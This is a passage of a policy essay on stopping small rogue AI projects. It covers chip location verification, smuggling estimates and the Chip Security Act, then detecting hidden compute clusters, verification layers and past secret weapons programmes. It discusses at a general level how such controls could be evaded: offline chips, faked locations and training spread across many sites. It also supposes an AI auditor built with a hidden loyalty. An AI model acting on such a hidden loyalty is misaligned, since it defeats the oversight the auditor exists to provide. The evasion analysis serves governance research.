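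The weakness at this stage is that the records stay with the companies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, recommends a central registry of chips alongside any system for locating them. Officials could then compare what left the factory with what arrived, and a theft would show up as a shortfall. No small actor can build its own advanced chip factory, so a settlement that controlled new production would be strongest at this stage.

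Chips become harder to control once they go on sale. Interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons. American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American police have trouble intercepting them. Designers also often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is another chance to divert it.

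The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency in the US Department of Commerce, has trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on overseas buyers. American authorities have also hidden trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These methods catch smugglers, but often late. In the largest case so far, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. According to the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, the company had no room to store or use the servers it kept ordering, so comparing its orders with its buildings would have exposed the problem.

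Buyers of restricted chips can look legitimate. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and found that Chinese universities had acquired some of them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

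Nvidia now wants a customer list from each neocloud, a company that buys AI chips and rents them out, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The lists help with tracking rentals, which the movement of chips can't reveal.

### Finding a chip after the sale

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after the first export. Location verification is meant to provide a way. The term covers any technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, and the serious proposals combine inspections, owners' attestations and the timing of signals.

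An inspector visits the site, counts the chips and compares serial numbers with the sales records. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The count did not establish where the other 50,000 or so had gone. Epoch AI includes them in its smuggling data, with a large allowance for the chance that they never went to China. Visits can also fail. One order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips among those smuggled. An order of 16 chips would probably not trigger an inspection.

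An attestation is a statement by the owner, or by software on the owner's machines, about which chips it has and where they are. The best-known system is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025. It lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS auditors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, but gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e in Epoch AI's data, so 100,000 of them would be about 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

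Honest owners have their own reasons to track their chips, but tracking is harder when owners lie. Alphabet, for example, reportedly tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

Signal timing, or ping-based verification, depends less on the owner's honesty. Trusted servers at known places send a message to the chip and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key in its hardware, so that another machine can't answer in its place. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther from the server than

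d = 200 × t/2 = 100t kilometres

Using several servers in different places narrows down where the chip could be. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer than it is. If a chip that belongs in Singapore has gone to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a server in Singapore will get its reply after at least 26 milliseconds instead of the expected one or two. Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS considers it much easier to fake. IAPS also thinks developers could add signal timing to chips fairly cheaply, with software alone.

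### What CSET concluded

The most thorough assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged each method by whether officials could verify the result, how accurate it was, how secure it was against tampering and whether officials could repeat it. Only physical inspections and signal timing passed. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and location estimates based on the networks a chip connects to fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

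The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. The team recommends signal timing for the routine work and inspectors to follow up leads. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and an independent, BIS-certified operator to run the servers. CSET judges the system affordable but not cheap, and concludes that it would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs.

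The same report warns that the shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET estimates, as quoted by Voltgrid News, that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to reliably distinguish a licensed data centre from a warehouse in the same city. A well-resourced adversary might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in a Singapore server might be running an American company's regional cloud or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

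A rogue developer can train on machines with no internet connection, and an offline chip can't report its location. Officials would know which chip had stopped responding and who last bought it, but they would have to find it by other means. Chips also stop responding when they break or are put in storage, so with millions to track, inspectors would face many false alarms. They would presumably start with the largest groups of missing chips.

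That order of work suits export control, which Feldgoise told Tavenner broadly aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. He said that stopping all smuggling would be impossible. A settlement can tolerate much less leakage. A policy that caught every diversion of more than a thousand chips would be a great success by BIS's standards but would still miss the small lab.

### The Chip Security Act

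Congress may soon require some of this. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill originally aimed to put security mechanisms into advanced AI chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It was not law as of 5 December 2026, but on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. One of the other two chip bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class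 chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act has become looser since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader without legal training, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a tracking mechanism for exported chips, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Officials could choose signal timing, but periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would also count. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner who had notice could move chips before the auditors came. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until four years after the bill became law. The department could keep a register of the location and user of every exported chip,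 but would not have to.

For small actors, the bigger gap is geographical. The text covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover chips that a lab in the United States bought from an American reseller.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November MIT Technology Review published a different account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who cosponsors the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, and had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),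 which summarises the report, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

So the claim rests on one legislator who wants the bill to pass. It is still believable, partly because the bill requires so little. Even an inventory check would satisfy the committee's text, and two and a half weeks after the report Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers. The association's doubts are more convincing against a strict version, which would require signal timing on every chip and resistance to skilled tampering. Nobody has yet run such a system at scale.

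Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. His original plan, which Reuters reported in 2025, would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Blocking startup would close the silent-chip loophole, because a chip that could not prove its licence would be useless to a thief. It would also let whoever issues the licences disable other people's computers, and give attackers a strong reason to steal the licensing keys.

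China has not accepted any of these American measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's protest against the plan to put them in the defence bill. A settlement between the two countries would need a tracking system that both could trust, with servers and keys that neither controlled alone, and nobody has built one.

### The chips already sold

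Even if every new chip carried a tracker from tomorrow, millions without one would remain in use. The evidence on how many chips have already been diverted comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI's estimate of that smuggling is the most detailed, with a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's.

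Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had caught about 25% of smuggled chips, a figure based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. The median estimate from this method was 530,000 H100e.

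On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold, following an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The dealers are fairly easy to find because they advertise, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. This method gave a median of 700,000. The two methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, though they are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier put the total at 452,000 H100e. Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that smugglers were moving computers with its chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

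Nearly nine tenths of the 300,000 chips come from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. The smallest cases on the list include a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 chips and a college student with six. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 dealers, many selling a few dozen chips a month. So the known cases are mostly very large, and almost nothing is known about how much trade there is in lots of 16 or 100, the quantities a small actor would want.

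Plan A gives a much more optimistic estimate, that two cooperating governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. This is a forecast, since no one has tried to trace the world's stock. One way to judge it is to compare it with the smuggling data. If the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips is 3% of the world's compute, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100e, and the 1.5% that escaped would be about 330,000. To reach 98.5%, the governments would have to find half of the smuggled chips even if they found every chip sold legally. With Epoch AI's upper figure of 1.6 million, they would have to find about four fifths.

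The estimate could be right if China cooperates fully. Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but many are probably in the data centres of Chinese companies that would have little to fear from their own government. If China had signed the settlement, it could order these companies to declare their chips, offer an amnesty and question the dealers. Legally sold chips are mostly in large, well-documented sites. The estimate is much less plausible if China cooperates only in part, because the Chinese government would be responsible for finding the missing chips and is also the government most able to hide them.

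A high percentage of located chips can also be misleading about small actors' access to chips. The unlocated 1.5% would be enough for 20,000 clusters of 16 H100e. Small actors would have none of these chips if they were all in one secret government project, but any small actor might buy some if they were scattered among universities, bankrupt start-ups and second-hand dealers. Plan A's figure does not distinguish between these cases. A small actor's best source may be chips that an honest company bought legally, wrote off and sold without much paperwork.

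### Over decades

A hidden stock shrinks as chips fail, but the usual lifecycle of a few years partly reflects when chips stop being profitable to run, and a rogue developer is not trying to make a profit. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and no one replaced them, half the stock would be left after six and a half years and about a third after ten. Tracking can take advantage of these failures by controlling replacements and spare parts, but this would work slowly against the largest stocks. Of 330,000 hidden H100e, about 115,000 would still work after a decade.

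Most existing chips also predate the hardware that Fleet Intelligence relies on for signed reports. Governments can't add a secret key to a chip that lacks one, so they would depend on registration, inspections and second-hand sales records for older chips. Buying these chips might work better than ordering owners to register them, because owners would have some reason to come forward and the price would fall each year as the chips aged. The burden would fall on companies, universities and hobbyists who have done nothing wrong, but it would end eventually because the number of older AI chips is finite and shrinking.

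Consumer processors are a harder problem because their number is not shrinking. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about two fifths as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. Thirty-eight of them match the speed of 16 H100s, the MIRI limit, and cost about $76,000 instead of $500,000. They have nearly as much memory in total but no fast direct link to one another, so they would be inefficient for a large training run. At the long-run improvement rate of 1.3× a year, a card at the same price should match an H100's speed around 2028.

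A settlement that defines restricted chips by speed would eventually cover ordinary home computers as gaming cards get faster. If officials raised the threshold to keep pace, rogue developers could use faster unmonitored chips each year. If they left it unchanged, they would have to track computers in millions of households. A location check on gaming cards would require every owner's computer to report to an official server, and to stop working or raise an alarm if it was offline, resold or moved abroad. Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong and perhaps impossible. It would also reveal little, because nearly all the reports would come from people playing games.

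Manufacturers could instead limit how consumer cards work together. A game needs one fast card, while a training run needs many that exchange data quickly, so slow connections between cards would not affect most owners. Such locks have a poor record, though. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by the next year miners had software that restored the full speed. A limit in the hardware would be harder to remove, but better methods for training over slow connections would make it less effective too.

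New chip makers are easier to track than new chip owners. An advanced factory is enormous and needs specialised machines, and the makers of those machines can keep track of every one. The third bill in the American defence package would restrict sales of such machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, and Faisal reports that servicing restricted machines in China would need American permission. The servicing rule matters over decades, since complex machines stop working properly without maintenance. The direct cost falls on a few large companies and their customers, and ordinary owners would notice it only in the price of chips.

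Controlling chipmaking machines can keep the number of chipmakers small, but it can't stop a country with its own chip industry from producing chips without trackers or leaving some out of its accounts. China already makes AI chips. Inspectors would have to be inside its factories, and those of the American companies' suppliers, to compare the wafers that went in with the chips that came out.

The most serious change would be a new way of making chips that needed no rare machine. Tracking chips through the machines that make them works because the most advanced chips need ASML's lithography tools. Manufacturers with older tools can already make useful AI chips, though less efficiently, and the new method would remove the choke point entirely. Inspectors might still notice a factory's materials, skilled staff or power use, but these are signs of a working project, not of a stolen chip. While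 making a competitive processor takes a plant that costs billions of dollars, this is a route for states. If a workshop could do it, inspectors could not count chips as they left a factory, and no tracking scheme now under discussion would help.

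## Finding a hidden project

If chip tracking fails somewhere, a rogue developer could be running a cluster that no inspector knows about. The cluster would still use electricity, occupy a building, cost money and need staff. Inspectors can look for each of these, though they are much more likely to find a large project than a small one.

### Power, buildings and money

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, based on cluster figures from Sastry and colleagues. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates 100 megawatts with the supply of 80,000 households, which is also 1.25 kilowatts each. So a chip uses about as much power as a home. A state with 500,000 hidden chips would have to supply the equivalent of half a million homes without grid engineers or foreign satellites noticing. A thousand chips use as much as a village, and 16 use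 as much as a small block of flats. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so infrared satellite images can help locate a large site, but they are little help in finding a single room of servers.

A large data centre also needs specialised equipment besides chips, and the firms that sell it keep records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors ask for those records. It also proposes that they visit data centres during construction, as International Atomic Energy Agency staff do at nuclear facilities, to check that the building matches its plans and has no hidden rooms.

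Auditors can check whether an organisation's accounts add up and whether its stated purposes make sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute to simulate the weather. But sixteen chips, the MIRI limit, cost about $500,000, which is an ordinary purchase for many firms.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, audits and supplier records only as supplements, because a determined evader could defeat them even if inspectors used them well. These checks still have some value, since avoiding one usually takes extra money and contractors, and each contractor is a possible witness. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that an agreement could rely mainly on searching for secret data centres, though they think this might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. The later MIRI draft, which Scher co-wrote, is more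 optimistic and puts that threshold at around 10,000 chips.

### People who know

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 credits 529 and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. These counts leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues base half of their scheme on the difficulty of keeping so many people quiet.

The pool of specialists is also small enough to watch, as the MIRI draft proposes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*). If a well-known researcher left a lab and had no visible employer, investigators would have a lead. Most such leads would have innocent explanations, such as parental leave or starting an ordinary company, and researchers would have to accept a degree of surveillance that people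 in few other professions face.

A simple formula shows why the number of insiders matters. If each of n people has a chance p of revealing the project in any year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reveals it within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project. A project with 300 insiders would have a 99.8% chance of exposure within two years, while one with 20 would have a 33% chance. Small actors need few people, especially if they follow a published recipe, so detection through insiders is weakest against them.

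Automation will make it even harder to learn about a hidden project from insiders, because fewer humans will know what a project is doing if AI systems do most of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain as leaders and maintenance staff. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but that person would then also know about the project.

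### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing jobs were what the operator said they were, that those jobs complied with the rules, that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the whole system is only as effective as that task.

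Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The table gives rough ratings. Those for a single building are extrapolated, because Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

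| Layer | Hidden state-sized project | Hidden cluster in one building | Misuse of declared compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Only if chips refuse to run without permission | Only if chips refuse to run without permission | Precise in principle |
| Recorders of traffic between chips | Little use | Little use | Good if they see all the traffic |
| Power and other sensors | Little use | Little use | Good for large diversions |
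| Whistleblower programmes | Good, given time | Weak | Good if many staff know |
| Interviews | Good, given time | Weak | Good if many staff know |
| National intelligence | Good | Weak without a tip | Fair |

Most verification hardware does little against a hidden project because it is installed on machines that inspectors already know about. Hardware measures against hidden clusters depend on tracking each chip's owners or on chips and servers that lock themselves when they lack permission. Once an unlocked chip is no longer tracked, inspectors must rely on people to find it.

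Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up both within a year, with asylum for those who come forward, reporting channels that withstand state surveillance, and interviews on neutral ground. Baker and colleagues would add rewards, as well as regular in-person meetings so that an employer could not quietly cut off an informant. They would also let employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, since a technician may not know that a job is forbidden but can recognise that the declaration does not match the work.

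Most of these measures need the cooperation of an employer or a government, but intelligence agencies can work without it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. A small lab in a third country would threaten both, but they have less motive to search for it than to watch each other.

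Research on verification has focused on states. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that will spend billions of dollars on evasion, and leave less capable opponents to future work. A private lab lacks a state's powers, but its small size makes it harder to find.

### Misuse of declared compute

A faction that diverts chips from a licensed data centre faces different checks, because inspectors already know where its chips are. The main check is compute accounting, in which the operator declares each large job, including its code, data and chip-hours. Inspectors rerun random pieces of these jobs on machines they trust and check that the results match. Sensors estimate the site's total work, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

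Random checks work well unless the false share of the record is very small. If 1% of the declared work is false and every rerun gives a reliable answer, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. A diversion that lasted only days would take many more checks to find.

Baker and colleagues say that checks made from outside the chips, by sensors or traffic recorders, have limited precision. If the estimate of total work at a site with 100,000 chips were wrong by 5%, inspectors could miss the equivalent of 5,000 chips. That many chips would exceed the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit within a week, though they would take years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Such checks suit the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared fraction of the work matters little, but become less adequate as dangerous training needs less compute. Traffic recorders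 and features inside the chips might still let inspectors check even small-scale use of the most advanced models.

Both of those tools are far from ready. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features, and Baker and colleagues think current AI chips are unlikely to withstand a skilled attacker. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. The best traffic recorders need new designs for the equipment next to the chips, and inspectors might need millions of them. Barnett and colleagues graded the readiness of many such tools in July 2025. Monitoring with special hardware, monitoring with software and automated auditors all got the lowest grade, meaning no working prototype existed.

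Rodriguez and Cox report a more encouraging estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare and that the verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Fitting devices to existing chips would be much cheaper than replacing the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one such device, a secure processor sealed in with the chip, could be ready in one to three years. But nobody has shown that any of these devices can resist a skilled and determined insider.

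Simpler measures, such as inspections, cameras and limits on the connections between chips, are available sooner, and all three got the highest grade. A faction also has many colleagues who might notice its project, and under Plan A it would have to deceive the rival power's auditors as well as its own government's. It is most dangerous if it controls the people who receive the alarms, so the monitoring results should go to more than one government.

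Inspectors must also work out what caused an odd result, since faulty sensors and sloppy records would be far more common than conspiracies. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating the specific machines, and only then demanding closer monitoring or a pause. They also propose judging a government partly by whether it reports a violation on its own territory before outsiders find it. This would help distinguish a government deceived by a rogue lab from one protecting it.

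### Training across many sites

Developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, such as the MIRI draft's 16 H100 equivalents, is a weaker safeguard than it was.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many participants contribute chips and no central body is in charge. Both have benefited from methods that let groups of chips exchange data less often, sometimes 500 times less often. Start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. As of mid-2025, those models did worse on tests than others of the same size, and Kryś and colleagues were unsure how much of the gap would remain.

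Decentralised training by volunteers would be hard to stop, because there would be no operator whom inspectors could order to shut it down. It would also be hard to keep secret, because the project would have to recruit strangers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak and passed 10^18 FLOP a second. On paper, that equals only about 1,000 H100s, and Kryś and colleagues warn that this figure does not translate directly to AI training. Distributed training by one organisation is a more serious problem for a settlement, since it can involve far fewer people.

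Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors would have to monitor smaller sites. They also favour capping the data that can enter and leave a group of chips, so that 128 chips might work together at full speed but be unable to join a larger run. Such a cap is less effective against methods that exchange less data.

Regulators could require cloud companies to verify customers who rent chips and to share information about suspicious jobs. Kryś and colleagues were pessimistic about this in 2025, because a single provider sees only part of a divided run and the necessary rules were developing too slowly. Seferis and Fist are more hopeful in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (2026). Compute structuring means splitting or altering a job to stay under a regulatory threshold. They designed a way to detect it from what cloud providers can realistically observe, tested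 it against a range of evasion scenarios, and concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", though they discuss future trends that could defeat their method. Their result supports rules for cloud companies, but a rogue with its own unregistered chips would not use those companies.

Spreading a training run across several sites does not reduce the compute it needs. A rogue developer still has to get the same number of chips, and perhaps more to make up for slower connections. Better methods for distributed training therefore weaken limits on cluster size much more than they weaken the tracking of individual chips.

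### Secret weapons programmes

Past weapons programmes show how long large projects have stayed secret. The date ranges below end when each programme was publicly or conclusively exposed, though foreign intelligence agencies suspected several of them earlier.

| Programme | Hidden for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | about 9 years, 1982–1991 | Defeat in war, free access for inspectors, a defector |
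| A. Q. Khan's network | about 16 years, 1987–2003 | Agents inside the network, a seized cargo |
| Iran's enrichment programme | about 17 years, 1985–2002 | An exile group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | at least 2 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence |
| Soviet biological weapons | about 16 years, 1973–1989 | A defector |
| Aum Shinrikyo | about 5 years, 1990–1995 | Its own attack |

Iraq is the classic example of how inspections fail when they cover only declared sites. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the facilities. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly accounted for Iraq's declared material while thousands of people worked on enrichment elsewhere. The agency later negotiated agreements that open some neighbouring non-nuclear buildings to inspection. An AI settlement that monitored only licensed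 data centres would have the same gap.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* argues that Iran's plant at Fordow was too small to be of much use to a weapons programme by itself. A plausible explanation is that Iran planned several secret plants and outsiders found only one. The historical record includes only the programmes that somebody discovered, so it probably makes detection look more successful than it was.

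The Soviet biological weapons programme gives reason to doubt that insiders would expose a hidden project. It employed tens of thousands of people after Moscow had signed the treaty banning such weapons. If each of 30,000 workers had a 1% chance of talking each year, the formula above would predict about 4,800 disclosures over 16 years. But conclusive evidence reached the West through one senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. Most workers knew only fragments, and the state punished disloyalty and controlled the borders. When an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in 1979, the government blamed contaminated meat, and the dispute over the cause lasted for years. A private lab in an open country would find it much harder to silence its staff, though it would have far fewer of them.

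A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through workshops and middlemen in several countries. His network is the closest parallel to the trade in smuggled chips. It needed parts that few firms could make, so intelligence agents could follow its orders and shipments. It also sold designs, which buyers could keep after the network collapsed, just as a rogue lab could keep a stolen training method.

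Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best parallel for a wealthy private faction. It had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited trained scientists. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and in 1993 it sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed seven people with it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Neighbours had complained of smells from the group's compound, and police later found chemical traces in the soil nearby. Police were planning a raid when the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The authorities had evidence but were slow to connect it, and a hidden AI lab would not leave chemical traces. But Aum's failures suggest that money and a few scientists do not guarantee a working weapon.

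Detection took years in most of these cases, but an AI project may take less time. Under the earlier assumptions, 500,000 hidden chips could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 47 days. Preparation would take longer and would offer chances to notice the project, but the methods that exposed Iraq after nine years would still need to work within months. Enrichment plants also run continuously and release particles that inspectors can sample nearby, whereas the result of a finished AI run fits on a few storage drives.

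### Lie detectors and AI inspectors

*Plan A* says that by 2040 in its scenario, better lie detectors and AI monitoring that preserves privacy would make the parties very confident that no covert project existed. The covert project it considers has around 500,000 H100e, in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029. Without the new tools, *Plan A* is less confident but still thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of that size. Its list of further research calls both tools "AI Silver Bullet" technologies and asks people to accelerate them, so neither is yet available in the form the scenario needs.

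A reliable lie detector would greatly help governments check on each other. Each side could ask the other's ministers, generals and chip suppliers whether they knew of a secret project, and a refusal to answer would be a warning. But an honest official may know nothing about a lab of ten people. To find that lab, inspectors would have to question AI specialists.

Suppose investigators tested 20,000 specialists, ten of whom worked for a rogue lab, with a device that was right 99% of the time about both liars and honest people. It would catch about ten rogue workers and wrongly accuse about 200 other people, so only about one accusation in 21 would be correct. A second test would remove most false alarms only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, and an anxious person might fail both. The testing would produce a useful list of leads, but it would require interrogating thousands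 of innocent people who would often have a legal right to refuse.

Baker and colleagues say that a lie detector would make interviews much more reliable, but they decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it. A government could use it to identify its own whistleblowers, which would directly damage the settlement because much of the search for hidden projects depends on them.

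Privacy-preserving AI monitoring is less troubling. An AI auditor could read a company's code, data and logs, report only whether the company had followed the rules, and then have its memory wiped. Human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, so governments are reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect everything. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a version might be feasible within one to four years if the AI was competent, trustworthy and hard to trick. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so trust is probably now the harder problem. Each side would need to know that the other had not built a hidden loyalty into the auditor.

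Such an auditor would greatly improve the monitoring of declared data centres, and so would help against factions. It could help find hidden clusters only if governments also let it search electricity, sales or bank records, which cover everyone. It might then find patterns that human analysts would miss. But *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will matter more, because AI will fill the world with noise and disinformation while making technical surveillance cheap. Counterintelligence services could also use AI to predict where a foreign officer will try to meet an agent.

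Plan A's claim is therefore believable for a state-sized project, if the technology is developed and both governments submit to it, but much weaker for a small lab whose own government does not know it exists. Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to prevent violations at a fixed level of compute forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see its long-term role as keeping the most advanced systems under supervision, so that defenders can learn what new AI can do and prepare before others have it.

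## Whether a small rogue system could do great harm despite better-equipped defenders

Inspectors will probably miss some small projects. How much harm those projects could do depends partly on how well everyone else can defend against them. A system that could break into most of the world's important computers today might achieve little ten years from now if stronger AI had already found the weaknesses and engineers had fixed them. If the settlement had stopped everyone from building that stronger AI, the same system might still succeed.

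### Why large developers usually get there first

Over time, the access effect brings a given capability within reach of smaller developers. But as methods and chips improve, a fixed budget also buys more capability each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. This helps the largest developers too, so one that spends far more than a rogue stays ahead as long as extra compute keeps producing extra capability.

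In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz consider two dangerous capabilities, X and Y, of which Y is harder to reach. The largest developer reaches X first, and by the time a smaller company can train a model with X, the largest developer has Y. Each danger therefore appears first in a company that governments can supervise. Heim and Pilz call the time before anyone else can reproduce it the critical period, and they expect it to be short. During this period, the leader could warn governments and use its model to find software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them.

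Suppose the leader trains with 10^28 FLOP and a rogue lab with 1,000 H100e can use 1.6×10^25 FLOP in a year. The ratio is about the same as between the owners of 10,000 and 16 chips, so the critical period would again last between two and ten years, depending on how fast methods improve. If it lasted only two years, defenders would have little time to rewrite the software of hospitals and power grids.

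The leader also has to notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who don't test thoroughly may learn what a model can do only after its release. Some dangers may appear first in smaller models. Specialised biology models can need very little compute. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which supervision begins in the MIRI draft. A small group could be the first to build a harmful model of that kind.

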